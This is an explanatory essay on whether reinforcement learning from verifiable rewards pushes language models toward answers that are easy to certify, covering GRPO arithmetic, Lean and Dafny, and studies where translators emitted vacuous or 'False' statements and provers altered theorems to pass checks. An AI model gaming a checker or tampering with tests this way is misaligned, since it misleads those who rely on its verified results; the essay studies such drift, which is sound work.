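# Do models trained on automatic checks drift toward answers that are easy to certify?

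## What it means for an answer to be easy to certify, and how training can favour it

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, or RLVR, trains AI models on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model writes several answers to a problem, a checker accepts or rejects each one, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make answers like the accepted ones more likely. The checker, or verifier, may be a program that compares a final number with an answer key, a test suite that runs the model's code, a proof checker, or a second AI model with grading instructions. Because no person has to read the answers, a training run can process hundreds of thousands of them.

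An answer is easy to certify when the checker is likely to accept it. Good answers can be easy to certify, as a short correct proof is, but on some problems the answer most likely to pass is not the one anyone wanted. A model asked to prove a hard theorem may instead prove an easier one with similar wording. A model asked to describe a scientist's career may give only the few facts that every encyclopedia carries. If the checker accepts such answers more often than it accepts serious attempts at the real task, training on its verdicts could move the model toward them. Drift toward easy certification means that answers become more likely to be accepted but less useful for the task the designers meant.

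### Training on a verdict

Lambert and colleagues coined the name RLVR in *Tulu 3* (2024), their report on training a family of open language models. The usual method at the time scored answers with a reward model, a neural network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Lambert and colleagues replaced it with a simple function. For grade-school arithmetic problems, the function extracted the last number in the model's answer, compared it with the answer key, and returned 10 for a match and 0 otherwise. Training then maximised the average reward minus a penalty for moving far from the starting model.

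Training on automatic checks can improve a model's accuracy. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, started with a model that had not been fine-tuned on worked solutions and rewarded it only for correct final answers, passed tests and a prescribed format. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The researchers did not use neural reward models for the reasoning problems because they had seen models learn to exploit them in long training runs.

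A fixed rule is appealing because flattery cannot sway it. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) puts this view most strongly: "The model cannot trick a compiler or a formal proof checker." The same survey also warns of solutions that pass but fail to generalise, "satisfying the letter of the code but not the spirit". A textbook, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), lists passing verification without being correct as the only way left for RLVR to fail, but this is a significant exception.

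How training could favour answers that are easy to certify depends on the rule that turns verdicts into updates, which is usually GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). GRPO has the model answer the same problem several times and uses the group's average reward as the standard for how well it should have done. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) gives an example with four answers whose rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1, so the average is 0.5. Training makes the two right answers more likely because their rewards are above the average, and the two wrong ones less likely because theirs are below it. The difference between an answer's reward and the average is called its advantage.

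Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how much they differ. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu et al., 2025) drops that division in a variant called Dr. GRPO. If rewards are pass-or-fail and a fraction ρ of the group passes, then without the division an accepted answer has advantage 1 − ρ and a rejected one has −ρ. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) shows that with the division these become √((1−ρ)/ρ) and −√(ρ/(1−ρ)). Both versions depend only on the verdicts, so two accepted answers to the same problem get the same advantage, even if one is much better.

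### One group of eight answers

Suppose a group of eight answers to a hard problem contains four weak answers, which claim something true but easier than what the problem asked for, and four full attempts, one of which succeeds. To the person who set the problem, a weak answer is worth 0.2, a correct full answer 1.0 and a failed one nothing. The checker accepts the four weak answers and the correct full one. If each accepted answer earns a reward of 1 and each rejected answer earns 0, the mean reward is 0.625.

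| Answers | Number | Reward | Advantage | Advantage after division | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, accepted | 4 | 1 | +0.375 | +0.775 | 0.2 |
| Full, accepted | 1 | 1 | +0.375 | +0.775 | 1.0 |
| Full, rejected | 3 | 0 | −0.625 | −1.291 | 0 |

The full attempts average (0.375 − 3 × 0.625) / 4 = −0.375. A model cannot predict which of its attempts will succeed, so this average is what matters for the choice of approach. Dividing by the standard deviation changes its size but not its sign. Training therefore pushes against full attempts, even though they are more valuable. One in four succeeds, which makes a full attempt worth 0.25 on average, against 0.2 for a weak answer.

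The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. As long as weak answers always pass, training favours them over full attempts whenever full attempts succeed less than 100% of the time, even though full attempts are worth more on average once they succeed over 20% of the time. If the checker could reward each answer according to its value, the mean reward would be 0.225. Weak answers would average 0.025 below that mean and full attempts 0.025 above it, so training would favour full attempts instead.

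Two factors can limit the shift toward weak answers. First, the one full attempt that passed gets the same boost as the weak answers, so the model may also become better at the real problem, and as its success rate rises, the pressure against full attempts shrinks. Arithmetic on a single group doesn't show whether the model will improve at the problem faster than it shifts toward weak answers. Second, GRPO reweights what the model already writes, so a shortcut that never appears in a sample gets no reinforcement.

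Problems the model cannot yet solve are the most vulnerable to weak answers that pass the check. Bay and Yearick (2026) proved in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that for pass-or-fail rewards, the size of a GRPO update scales with the group's standard deviation, which is √(k(G−k))/G when k of G answers pass. It is zero when all the verdicts agree. On a problem the model solves 5% of the time, about two-thirds of groups of eight contain no success and so produce no update. If one weak answer passes and the other seven fail, its advantage is 0.875, or 2.65 after dividing by the standard deviation, the highest an answer in a group of eight can get. The update from that group only trains the model to write more weak answers.

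The same identity implies that the update is zero again once all eight answers are weak and all eight pass, so training stops there and does not move the model back toward full attempts. In the invented example, the average reward would by then have risen from 0.625 to 1.0 while the average worth fell from 0.225 to 0.2. That drop is small, and the larger loss is that the model never acquired skill at full attempts.

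*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses the general case by splitting accepted answers into correct ones and false positives, which pass although they fail the intended task. If p is the probability that an answer is accepted and q is the share of accepted answers that are false positives, then correctness is p(1 − q), but the reward depends only on p. Training raises p, which increases correctness, but it may also raise q, and correctness falls if the effect of q is larger. In simulations with a simple one-step learner, the outcome depended on the initial share of false positives among accepted answers. At 10%, reward and correctness rose together; at 30%, correctness rose and then fell; at 50%, it fell throughout.

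Moya and colleagues also used GRPO to train Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, to replace a string of digits according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and a right ending, so the model could pass by copying it. After 20 rounds, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had planted this shortcut and fine-tuned the model on examples of it beforehand, so the experiment shows how far the drift can go under favourable conditions but not how often ordinary training meets those conditions.

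Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) modelled a related problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, in which an employee divides effort among several tasks, some easy to measure and some not. Stronger performance pay for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others when the tasks compete for the employee's time. Their best-known example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores and who therefore neglects curiosity and creative thinking. They concluded that a fixed wage can work better than performance pay even when one task can be measured well. The analogy is limited because a language model earns no wage and has no effort to save. But the competition between tasks has a close parallel in training. The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to one, so raising the probability of one answer lowers the combined probability of the rest.

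### Just enough Lean and Dafny

The clearest examples come from formal verification, where the checker is rarely wrong about what it is given to check. Readers need only two languages to follow them.

Lean is a programming language in which one can write mathematical theorems and have a computer check their proofs. A small theorem looks like this:

```
theorem even_sum (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) : Even (a + b) := by
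  exact ha.add hb
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement that if two natural numbers a and b are both even, so is their sum. Everything after it is the proof. When Lean accepts the file, the proof establishes the statement. Lean cannot check whether the statement means the same as the textbook sentence somebody wanted to prove, because it has no access to the textbook. If someone changed `Even (a + b)` to `Even (a + a)` and adjusted the proof to match, Lean would accept a correct proof of a different theorem. A formal statement that means the same as the informal problem is called a faithful formalization.

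Lean also lets users mark unfinished work with `sorry`, which the Lean community's *Mathlib Manual* describes as a temporary placeholder that closes the current goal. Lean warns when a proof contains `sorry`, and a user can list the axioms behind a theorem and look for `sorryAx`, the axiom that `sorry` uses. According to Lean's reference manual, that axiom can prove anything and should not appear in finished proofs. A training pipeline that checks for errors but ignores warnings would therefore reward theorems without proofs. A system that only translates problems into Lean, however, can legitimately end a statement with `sorry`. Lean's acceptance then shows that the statement is well formed, but not that it is true or correctly translates the problem.

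Dafny is a programming language with a verifier that tries to prove a program correct for all permitted inputs, where ordinary tests try only some. The programmer writes a specification next to the code:

```
method Max(a: int, b: int) returns (m: int)
  ensures m >= a && m >= b
  ensures m == a || m == b
{
  if a >= b { m := a; } else { m := b; }
}
```

An `ensures` clause is a postcondition, which states what must be true of the output, and a `requires` clause is a precondition, which limits the inputs. `Max` has no precondition, which according to Dafny's *Specifications* chapter is equivalent to `requires true`, so it must work for every input. When a method does have a precondition, the method's code can assume it holds, and Dafny checks it at each call to the method.

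Koenig and Leino, in *Getting Started with Dafny*, count a program as correct when it does what the programmer intended. The clauses are the verifier's only record of that intention. Without the second `ensures` line above, a method that always returns the larger number plus one verifies. Without either line, any code that terminates without an error verifies. A specification that permits everything in this way is vacuous. Stricter `requires` clauses have a similar effect. With `requires a == b`, the method can return `a` without comparing anything. With `requires false`, every body verifies, but no program can ever call the method.

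### How a poor answer comes to be paid

Lean and Dafny work as intended in these examples, so whenever training rewards a poor answer, it helps to identify exactly where the fault lies, because different faults need different fixes.

Sometimes the checker makes a mistake. A program that extracts the final answer from a page of working may pick up the wrong number, or an AI grader may pass a proof with a gap. The remedy is a better checker, which would have given the opposite verdict on the same question.

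When a theorem has been weakened or a Dafny specification requires too little, the checker's verdict is correct but applies to a different statement from the one the designers had in mind. Fixing this requires changing the statement or who controls it, because a more accurate proof checker would return the same verdict. On balance, test suites with gaps belong in the same category, since the program did pass the listed tests and the mistake is treating those tests as the whole task.

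Some answers come with nothing to check. A claim that a program has a bug can be certified by an input that makes the program crash, but there is usually no certificate for a claim that it has no bugs, or for "I don't know". The designer still has to choose a reward for these answers, and its size determines how confident a model must be before a checkable answer has the higher expected reward. If the model gives uncheckable answers too often, that reward was set too high.

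An answer that is merely easy to certify passes a checker that is running as designed. Tampering is a separate security problem, in which a model interferes with whatever produces the verdict, for instance by overwriting the test file or making its program report success before any test has run. Sealing off the checker would stop tampering, but answers that are merely easy to certify would still pass.

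### What drift would look like, and what would show it

Answers can drift in three ways. A model can change the problem, as when a theorem prover with write access to the theorem rewrites it. It can keep the problem but claim less, by giving a weaker postcondition or stating only a few safe facts. Or it can skip hard cases, by answering the easy questions and declining the rest, or by proving a result only for small numbers. These categories can overlap. For example, a model that writes its own specification and makes it too weak has changed the problem by claiming less.

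Each of these can also be the right thing to do. Cutting a false conjecture down to the part that holds is good mathematics, a biography with fewer invented facts is a better biography, and a model that does not know the answer ought to admit it. A shift toward modest answers therefore counts as drift only when there is evidence that their value fell, or rose less than it would have under a better reward.

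Attributing weak answers to training first requires comparing the same model before and after training on the same problems. Language models write weak answers even without RLVR, so a high rate at the end of training could have been there at the start. Some of the rate may also come from the wording of the task. If the instructions allow an easier reading, a model that takes it has followed them. Closing the loophole in the wording and measuring the rate again would show how much the wording contributed.

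The training reward cannot serve as the measure in that comparison. Moya and colleagues prove a strong version of this for two worlds with the same checker, one where every accepted answer is correct and one where some are wrong. The complete training record, including every answer, verdict and gradient, has the same distribution in both, so no monitor can tell them apart from that record alone. The theorem covers monitors with no outside knowledge of what is correct. A person who reads the answers or a stricter second checker has such knowledge, so an audit using either can reveal errors that more logging cannot.

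*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a Dafny training run in which the model quickly learned to collect the verifier's reward over an estimated 199,662 verifier calls, while its results on training and held-out problems diverged. The reward lumped together valid syntax, real solutions, exploited quirks of the prompt, and changes to the problem that got past the anti-cheating checks, so a rising reward curve could have reflected any mixture of them.

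Even a drop on an independent measure does not show what caused it. In *Tulu 3*, RLVR raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on grade-school mathematics from 84.3% to 87.6%, but its score on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common falsehoods, fell from 56.1 to 55.0, and its average on safety tests fell from 87.2 to 85.5. These drops might be a side effect of the reward, ordinary forgetting, or noise. Noise is a plausible explanation when tests are small. Verma reports that a ranking based on 36 questions changed when the test grew to 500.

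Researchers therefore need a control run with the same starting model, problems and amount of training, but with a reward or correction that removes the suspected advantage of the easy answer. For the digit experiment's control, Moya and colleagues trained a second set of models from the same fine-tuned starting point, with a correction that used true correctness labels for accepted answers. These models reached 97.2% correct when every accepted answer was audited and 95.2% when only a quarter were, against 2.2% for GRPO alone. This contrast makes it possible to attribute the collapse to what the checker rewarded, since further training by itself did not cause it.

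## A translator into Lean that learned to write empty statements

Most mathematics exists only as prose and formulas, so someone has to translate a textbook theorem into Lean before Lean can check a proof of it. Autoformalization is the automatic version of this translation. The translator writes only the statement and puts `sorry` in place of the proof, so compiling shows only that the statement is well formed.

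Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *FormaRL*, trained small language models for this task with a reward that needs no example translations, although one of the models first had a short warm-up on 1,000 of them. The reinforcement learning used 859 informal problems from two collections, miniF2F (school and competition mathematics) and ProofNet (undergraduate mathematics). For each problem the model wrote four translations, and GRPO compared their rewards. A translation earned 1 if Lean compiled it and another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged that it had exactly the same conditions and conclusion as the original. Otherwise it earned 0. Training raised the share of ProofNet problems on which Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct passed both kinds of check from 4.04% to 26.15%.

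### Training with only one check

Huang and colleagues also trained the translator with each check switched off in turn. Without the consistency check, the model quickly settled on the same simple statement whatever the problem was. On ProofNet, 100% of its outputs compiled and 0% were consistent with the problem. One exercise asks for a proof that a holomorphic function (a complex function with a derivative) is constant if its imaginary part is constant. The model's translation was:

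```
theorem realPartConstantImpliesConstant : False := sorry
```

Only the name relates to complex analysis, and it refers to the wrong part of the function. The statement is `False`, which nobody could prove unless Lean's logic were inconsistent. But a reward for compiling doesn't require a proof, so under that reward `False` is about as easy to certify as a statement can be.

Before training, the starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, produced translations that compiled on 2.43% of ProofNet problems and passed both checks on 1.62%. At that rate, at least nine in ten groups of four would contain no compiling translation. If a trivial statement compiles while the other three translations in its group fail, it gets the largest possible boost. The same statement compiles on every problem, so it can get that boost on any of them. The model showed a little skill at the real task before training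 and none afterward, and only the reward differed from the successful run, so this is a clear case of drift caused by training.

Switching off the compiler check caused the opposite failure. The model copied the English problem into its answer, and the judge accepted 74.66% of these answers as consistent. Only 0.27% compiled (one problem in 371), and none passed both checks.

The combined reward blocks both tricks, since English prose doesn't compile and `False` doesn't match the problem. It did not put an end to empty statements, though. Huang and colleagues print a typical output of the model trained with both checks, for the same exercise, and its first assumption begins:

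```
∀ (z : ℂ), ∀ (U : Set ℂ), IsOpen U ∧ ...
```

Taken literally, this statement assumes that every set of complex numbers is open, whereas the exercise assumes only that one particular set is open. A set containing a single point is not open, so the assumption is false, and anything follows from a false assumption. The theorem is therefore vacuously true and has no bearing on holomorphic functions. A statement of this kind would pass even a checker that demanded a proof, which `False` would not.

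### What the judge lets through

Lean reliably checks whether a statement compiles, so the judge is the weak point of the combined reward. Huang and colleagues tested several judges on reference translations, which they should accept, and on versions that a language model had spoiled by adding, dropping or altering a condition or conclusion. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the judge used to score the final results, rejected 79.68% of the spoiled ProofNet translations. If its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of eight wrong drafts gets through is 1 − 0.7968⁸, or about 84%. To avoid this, Huang and colleagues sent only the first compiling draft to the judge when scoring results.

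That precaution does not apply during training, where several drafts of the same problem can reach the judge. DeepSeek-V3, the training judge, was stricter and rejected 93.53% of the spoiled translations, so four wrong drafts would all fail about 77% of the time. But training reinforces any wrong drafts the judge accepts. The spoiled translations also came from a model told to make mistakes, and the mistakes a translator makes during training may be quite different.

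A weaker training judge made the translations less faithful. Huang and colleagues tested this on uproof, their collection of textbook problems outside the training set, with sixteen attempts per problem. After training with DeepSeek-V3 as judge, the translator produced a compiling draft for 66.7% of problems, and half of those drafts passed the final consistency check. After training with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as judge, it produced a compiling draft for 79.8% of problems, but only 39% of those drafts passed, even though the same Qwen model did the final scoring.

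### Did the full reward cause drift?

To look for reward hacking, Huang and colleagues manually reviewed 100 outputs from each of two translators. Of the outputs from their own translator that compiled, they found 38.8% correct, while the Qwen judge accepted 50.4%. For RAutoformalizer, an existing translator trained on example translations, the figures were 25.0% and 37.4%. The judge's acceptance rate was about 12 percentage points too high for both translators, so they concluded that there was no evidence of hacking.

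This rules out a collapse like the one with `False`, but is a weak test for subtler failures. RAutoformalizer is a different model, so the comparison cannot show whether the judge wrongly accepted more outputs from Huang and colleagues' own translator as training went on. With 100 outputs each, sampling error could hide a difference of more than ten points between the two gaps. The review also used the wrong judge for this purpose, because a translator that had learned to exploit DeepSeek-V3's mistakes would not necessarily get wrong translations past Qwen.

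Huang and colleagues partly filled that last gap by having three judges rescore a translator built on another model, DeepSeek-Math-7B. On uproof it beat RAutoformalizer by 8.6% to 6.2% under Qwen, but only by 5.4% to 5.1% under DeepSeek-V3, the judge used in training. If the translator had learned to exploit its training judge, its lead would probably have been largest under that judge, but it was smallest. The lead looks fragile, however, because 0.3 points on 1,000 problems is three problems.

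Su, Zhang and Lyu (2026) report a before-and-after comparison in *SFT-GRPO Data Overlap as a Post-Training Hyperparameter for Autoformalization*. They trained Qwen3-8B with a reward of zero for translations that failed to compile and a judge's score between 0 and 1 for the rest. They then counted a compiling translation as faithful if the judge scored it at least 0.7. The test problems came from the Gaokao, China's university entrance exam, and the Putnam, an American undergraduate competition.

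| Test problems | Stage | Compiles | Compiles and faithful | Faithful share of compiling output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaokao | Before GRPO | 19.9% | 10.2% | 51% |
| Gaokao | After GRPO | 50.9% | 28.1% | 55% |
| Putnam | Before GRPO | 11.3% | 3.3% | 29% |
| Putnam | After GRPO | 36.1% | 11.9% | 33% |

The test scores show the translator getting better at faithful translation. Su and colleagues emphasise the widening gap between the compile rate and the faithful rate, which grew from 9.7 to 22.8 points on the Gaokao problems and from 8.0 to 24.2 on the Putnam. But that gap grows whenever more output compiles, even if the faithful share of the compiling output stays the same, and here that share rose slightly. Gemini Flash 3 supplied both the training reward and the test scores, so the scores would not reveal errors that it consistently misses.

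Partial credit can also reward false translations. One Putnam problem concerns a set S of rational numbers such that, for every rational r, exactly one of the following holds: r is in S, −r is in S, or r is zero. A translation by one of Su and colleagues' models required only that at least one hold. The set of all rationals meets this weaker condition, so the translated theorem is false, yet the judge gave it 0.5. If every other draft in the group failed to compile, standard GRPO would give this draft the same advantage as a perfect translation, because dividing by the standard deviation would cancel the lower score.

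### Rewarding statements that a prover can prove

Requiring a proof would rule out `False`, and Yu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) came close to requiring one in *Mathesis*. They first trained a translator with GRPO on the sum of a compile reward and a judge's reward. They then passed its accepted translations to a theorem prover and trained the translator to prefer those the prover could prove.

This favours statements that are too easy. Yu and colleagues give an example from an earlier translator, Kimina-Autoformalizer, in which the problem asks for a proof that a sequence is arithmetic and the translation assumes that it is. They also found that both Kimina-Autoformalizer and their own translator sometimes wrote statements whose conclusion was just `True`, which takes no work to prove. Some of these passed their semantic scorer, and Yu and colleagues excluded them from the results for the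 full pipeline. Reinforcement learning cannot be the whole explanation, because Kimina-Autoformalizer's makers trained it by a different method.

After the second stage, Yu and colleagues' prover solved 18.0% of Gaokao problems from the machine translations and 13.7% from translations written by experts. They suggest that provers have had less exposure to the experts' more careful style, and they accept that errors by the semantic scorer may explain part of the difference. The same gap would appear if the machine translations stated easier problems. Someone would have to read the proved statements to find out how much each explanation contributes.

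### Better ways to check the meaning

*ReForm* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained a translator to criticise and revise its own drafts. The final statement earns a reward if it compiles and a judge finds it consistent, and each critique earns a separate reward if a second judge finds it accurate. Each round is credited with the reward for its own critique plus a discounted share of later rewards, with the total capped at 1. Without the critique reward, the 8-billion-parameter model did just as well on miniF2F and ProofNet, but its score on Putnam problems fell from 57.3% to 52.1%.

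Human reviewers found 86.1% of this model's miniF2F translations and 69.4% of its ProofNet translations correct, close to the automatic judge's 87.7% and 65.6%. This is better evidence against hacking than Huang and colleagues had, but it still doesn't include a human review of the same model's translations from before reinforcement learning.

Chen and colleagues also had experts check the formal statements that people had written for the two collections, and the experts found errors of meaning in 16.4% of those in miniF2F and 38.5% of those in ProofNet. These errors complicate the earlier tests of judges, because Huang and colleagues counted the ProofNet references as correct. DeepSeek-V3 accepted 76.82% of those references, but if the version they used contained the same errors, a perfect judge would have accepted only about 61.5%. The best judge that Chen and colleagues tested agreed with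 the experts 85.8% of the time. A critique can point to a missing condition or a wrong range, but it is still a language model's opinion and does not certify that the formal statement is correct.

In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) use Lean to test whether a translation keeps the theorem's meaning. A language model generates probes from the informal theorem, which are related statements that should follow from the theorem, imply it, or do neither. Lean then tries to prove that the translation implies each probe and that each probe implies the translation. Both directions are needed because checking only what follows from a translation would miss one that claims too much, while checking only what implies it would miss one that claims too little.

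Their example is the theorem that a continuous function on a non-empty compact set attains its maximum. Here are the correct conclusion and one with its quantifiers swapped:

```
∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

The first line means that some point x has a value at least as large as that of every other point. The second means that for every point y there is a point x with a value at least as large, which is trivially true because x can be y. Both compile and have proofs, so a check for provability cannot tell them apart.

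Mohammad and Sheikh built DriftBench, a set of 2,183 informal statements paired with Lean translations, and altered many of the translations by fixed rules. Their method detected 89.6% of the altered translations, with a false-alarm rate of about 3%. A language-model judge detected 63.3%, a provability check 41.2%, and compiling alone 11.4%. The method did best on swapped quantifiers, at 94%, and worst on errors in the types of mathematical objects, at 66%. On 384 translations written by a model, it agreed with experts almost as well as the experts agreed with each other.

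The two-way test has a logical weakness because, in ordinary logic, anything implies a theorem that is already proved. Lean's library contains the maximum theorem, so Lean can "prove" that the swapped version implies it by citing the library and ignoring the swapped version. With unlimited proof search, any two theorems would count as equivalent. The test can catch a true but trivial translation only when Lean fails to find such a shortcut within the 30-second limit. It is more reliable with false translations, such as one that fails to exclude the empty set. Mohammad and Sheikh expect stronger provers to remove many false alarms, but stronger provers would also find more shortcuts.

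They acknowledge that the test cannot detect what they call convention drift, where a translation follows a different convention but every probe gives the same result. In their example, the source says that a group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective, and the translation makes the same claim for monoids, whose elements need not have inverses. The probes did not detect the problem, but a separate comparison of types did. The monoid version is false, so this is more than a difference of convention. For example, addition of two natural numbers sends only the pair (0,0) to 0, but it sends both (1,0) and (0,1) to 1.

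In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) prevent the library shortcut by requiring each proof in a two-way test to use the statement it starts from. Their test certified 113 of 183 pairs of accepted translations as equivalent and left the other 70 undecided, so a failure to certify is weak evidence that two translations differ. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) instead labels which part of a statement is unfaithful.

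Zhang and colleagues also found that compiler feedback can make translations less faithful even when the model isn't trained on the compiler's verdicts. They built an agent from GPT-5.2 that could revise its drafts using Lean's feedback. Its translations compiled for 87.2% of 227 university-level statements, but only 57.7% also passed two language-model judges. Human reviewers confirmed that most of the translations that compiled but failed the judges contained real errors. Lean's feedback accounted for most of the improvement in compiling, and nearly half of that improvement came from statements that failed the judges.

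Newer models make far fewer such errors. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each translated 83% of the statements acceptably in a single attempt, compared with 21% for GPT-5.2 itself. A closer review of the two newer models' 54 rejected translations found only four translation errors. If GPT-5.2's verdicts set the reward for models this good, most penalties for unfaithful translation would fall on correct translations.

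## Theorem provers that change the theorem

A theorem prover receives a theorem already stated in Lean and only has to prove it. But many language-model provers write out a complete Lean file that repeats the theorem before the proof, so they can change the theorem while copying it. Lean checks only the version in the file, so a separate program must compare the two statements to catch the change.

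In *GAR*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) measured how often provers change the theorem during training. Their method, generative adversarial reinforcement learning, trains a composer and a prover together. The composer takes two problems in ordinary English from a collection of 793,243 and combines them into a harder one. A separate translator puts the new problem into Lean, and problems that fail to compile are discarded. The prover then writes 16 proofs for each remaining problem, and Lean checks them. After each round, GRPO updates both models.

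The composer's reward for a problem is (1 − p) × (1 − m), where p is the share of the 16 proofs that pass and m is the share that alter the statement. If 4 proofs pass and 2 alter the statement, the reward is 0.75 × 0.875, or about 0.66. If no proof passes, the reward is zero, because the problem may be impossible. The prover earns 1 for a proof that leaves the statement unchanged and 0.5 for one that alters it. It trains only on problems where at least one but no more than half of its proofs pass.

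Even if accepted proofs of altered theorems get only half the reward, a model can still get more reward on hard problems by altering the theorem. Suppose a rejected proof gets no reward, an honest attempt passes 10% of the time, and an altered one passes 60% of the time. The altered attempt then gets an average reward of 0.3, compared with 0.1 for the honest one. In general, altering the theorem gives a higher average reward whenever it more than doubles the chance of acceptance. If the only accepted proofs in a group are altered ones, the penalty has no effect, because GAR divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the halving.

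### Training without the penalty

Wang and colleagues tested the penalty by removing it from both rewards and training Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, an open theorem prover. They measured the share of theorems that the prover altered in at least one of its 16 proofs. This share rose at every measurement, from 42.94% at step 0 to 74.11% at the last. With the penalty, the share stayed below 40%.

The model already altered theorems often at step 0, so this training amplified the behaviour but did not create it. Earlier training may have created it, since Goedel-Prover-V2 had already gone through heavy reinforcement learning.

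The size of the increase is hard to judge. A theorem counts once whether the prover altered it in one proof or in all 16, so a rate of 74% could mean that anywhere from 5% to 74% of the proofs changed the statement. The two runs also used different problems, because each had its own composer. Without the penalty, a composer receives no extra penalty for writing problems that the prover is likely to alter, so some of the rise may come from the problems. Removing the penalty from one model at a time would have separated its effect on the prover from its effect on the problems.

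On a fixed test set, both provers altered more problems after GAR training, even with the penalty. Wang and colleagues gave each prover 32 attempts at each of the 244 test problems in miniF2F. Goedel-Prover-V2 altered 24.18% of them (59 problems) before training and 27.05% (66) afterward. The rate for DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B nearly doubled, from 6.96% (17) to 13.11% (32). Wang and colleagues conclude that the penalty keeps the rate within a reasonable range, which may be true despite these increases.

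### Repairs and simplifications

A stricter rule would reject every altered statement, as some systems for verified programs reject edits to a specification. Wang and colleagues chose a milder penalty because provers learn to check and correct their own work, which can include the statement. They expected a ban to suppress self-correction and make the proofs less accurate, but they report no run that tests this.

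Some alterations could be genuine repairs, because faulty statements are common. Dong and Ma (2025), in *STP*, examined 20 random statements that their own prover had failed to prove. The statements came from LeanWorkbook, a collection of translated problems that GAR also draws on. Thirteen were unprovable, and at least nine of those were faithful translations of a faulty problem. One was this inequality, stated for all real numbers:

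9 / (a + b + c + √(3(ab + bc + ca))) ≤ 1/(a + b) + 1/(b + c) + 1/(c + a)

The inequality fails when a = −0.5 and b = c = 1, where the left side is 6 and the right side is 4.5. Whoever wrote the problem probably meant a, b and c to be positive, and adding that assumption repairs the statement. Also assuming that a = b = c makes the two sides equal and the proof trivial. A program that compares the text would flag both changes simply as added assumptions.

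GAR's count doesn't separate the two, so the share of repairs is unknown, although Wang and colleagues describe the alterations as simplifications and the rising rate as reward hacking. One way to estimate the share would be to require a prover that changes a statement to prove in Lean that the original is false, which the counterexample above would do. Lean could then certify that the statement needed changing, but not that the new version is right.

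### Proofs of unaltered theorems

Wang and colleagues counted any proof of an altered statement as wrong when scoring benchmarks. By that standard, Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 77.87% of the miniF2F problems before further training, 77.46% after three rounds of plain GRPO on existing problems, and 80.33% after GAR. GAR's gain over the original model is six problems out of 244. With an untrained composer, the score stayed at 77.87%.

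Wang and colleagues give no benchmark score for the prover trained without the penalty. Their ablation therefore shows that this prover altered more theorems, but not that it became worse at proving theorems as stated, which is also needed to show harmful drift.

Even a statement the prover leaves unaltered can differ from the intended exercise. Wang and colleagues print two ProofNet exercises that a GAR-trained prover solved and its base model did not. One is about primitive roots modulo a prime p, which are numbers of order p − 1, meaning that their (p − 1)th power is the first to leave remainder 1 when divided by p. The Lean statement requires order p instead, which no number has. The statement is therefore true only because it equates two conditions that can never hold. A prover that changed p to p − 1 would have proved the intended exercise, but the benchmark would have counted that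 as a failure.

The second exercise is to prove that x⁴ + 4x³ + 6x² + 2x + 1 is irreducible, meaning it cannot be factorised into simpler polynomials with integer coefficients. The printed proof is little more than `apply?`, a command that searches Lean's library for useful lemmas. If the search finds nothing that finishes the proof, `apply?` can close the goal with the axiom behind `sorry`. The library is unlikely to have a lemma that settles this polynomial, so the proof is probably empty. Wang and colleagues reject proofs that rely on `sorry`, but a filter that only searches for that word would miss this one.

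### Systems that choose which theorems to prove

Switching to an easier theorem is useful when it is practice for a harder one. Several systems train a conjecturer, a model that writes new theorems for a prover to practise on. If the conjecturer earned a reward whenever the prover succeeded, it could write trivial theorems.

Language models write many trivial theorems even without such a reward. In *LeanConjecturer* (Onda, Kasaura and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's o3 model wrote 12,289 statements in the style of files from Lean's library. Of the 10,950 that were valid Lean, 62% followed directly from a theorem already in the library or from an earlier conjecture.

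Dong and Ma's Self-play Theorem Prover (STP) rewards conjectures that are barely provable. One model serves as both conjecturer and prover. The conjecturer is given a theorem, its proof, and a lemma from that proof, and writes a related theorem. The prover makes 32 attempts at each conjecture and at each unproved problem from the dataset. The conjecturer then trains on the conjectures that were proved in one to eight of the 32 attempts, provided the successful proof uses the given lemma.

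The conjectures gave the prover far more to learn from than the dataset's unsolved problems did. At one point in a run with Isabelle, another proof language, only 131 of 2.5 million attempted proofs of those problems were correct, while the prover solved at least 47% of the conjectures. In Lean, STP proved 28.5% of the statements in LeanWorkbook, compared with 13.2% for the best earlier system.

The reward did not keep the conjectures varied. In early experiments, most ended up involving algebraic manipulation, even when the starting theorem was about number theory. Dong and Ma attribute this partly to the many inequalities in LeanWorkbook. They then gave more weight to conjectures that resembled the unproved problems, measuring resemblance with the model's own internal representations, and limited how often any one lemma could appear in the conjecturer's prompts. They give no figures for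 the narrowing, so its size is unclear.

A theorem that a model can barely prove can still claim very little. One of STP's starting theorems was that n − 1 divides nᵏ − 1 with no remainder. The conjecturer turned this into the weaker claim that the remainder is at most 1. Dong and Ma acknowledge that the bound is not tight, but think the conjecture may help the model connect algebra with number theory.

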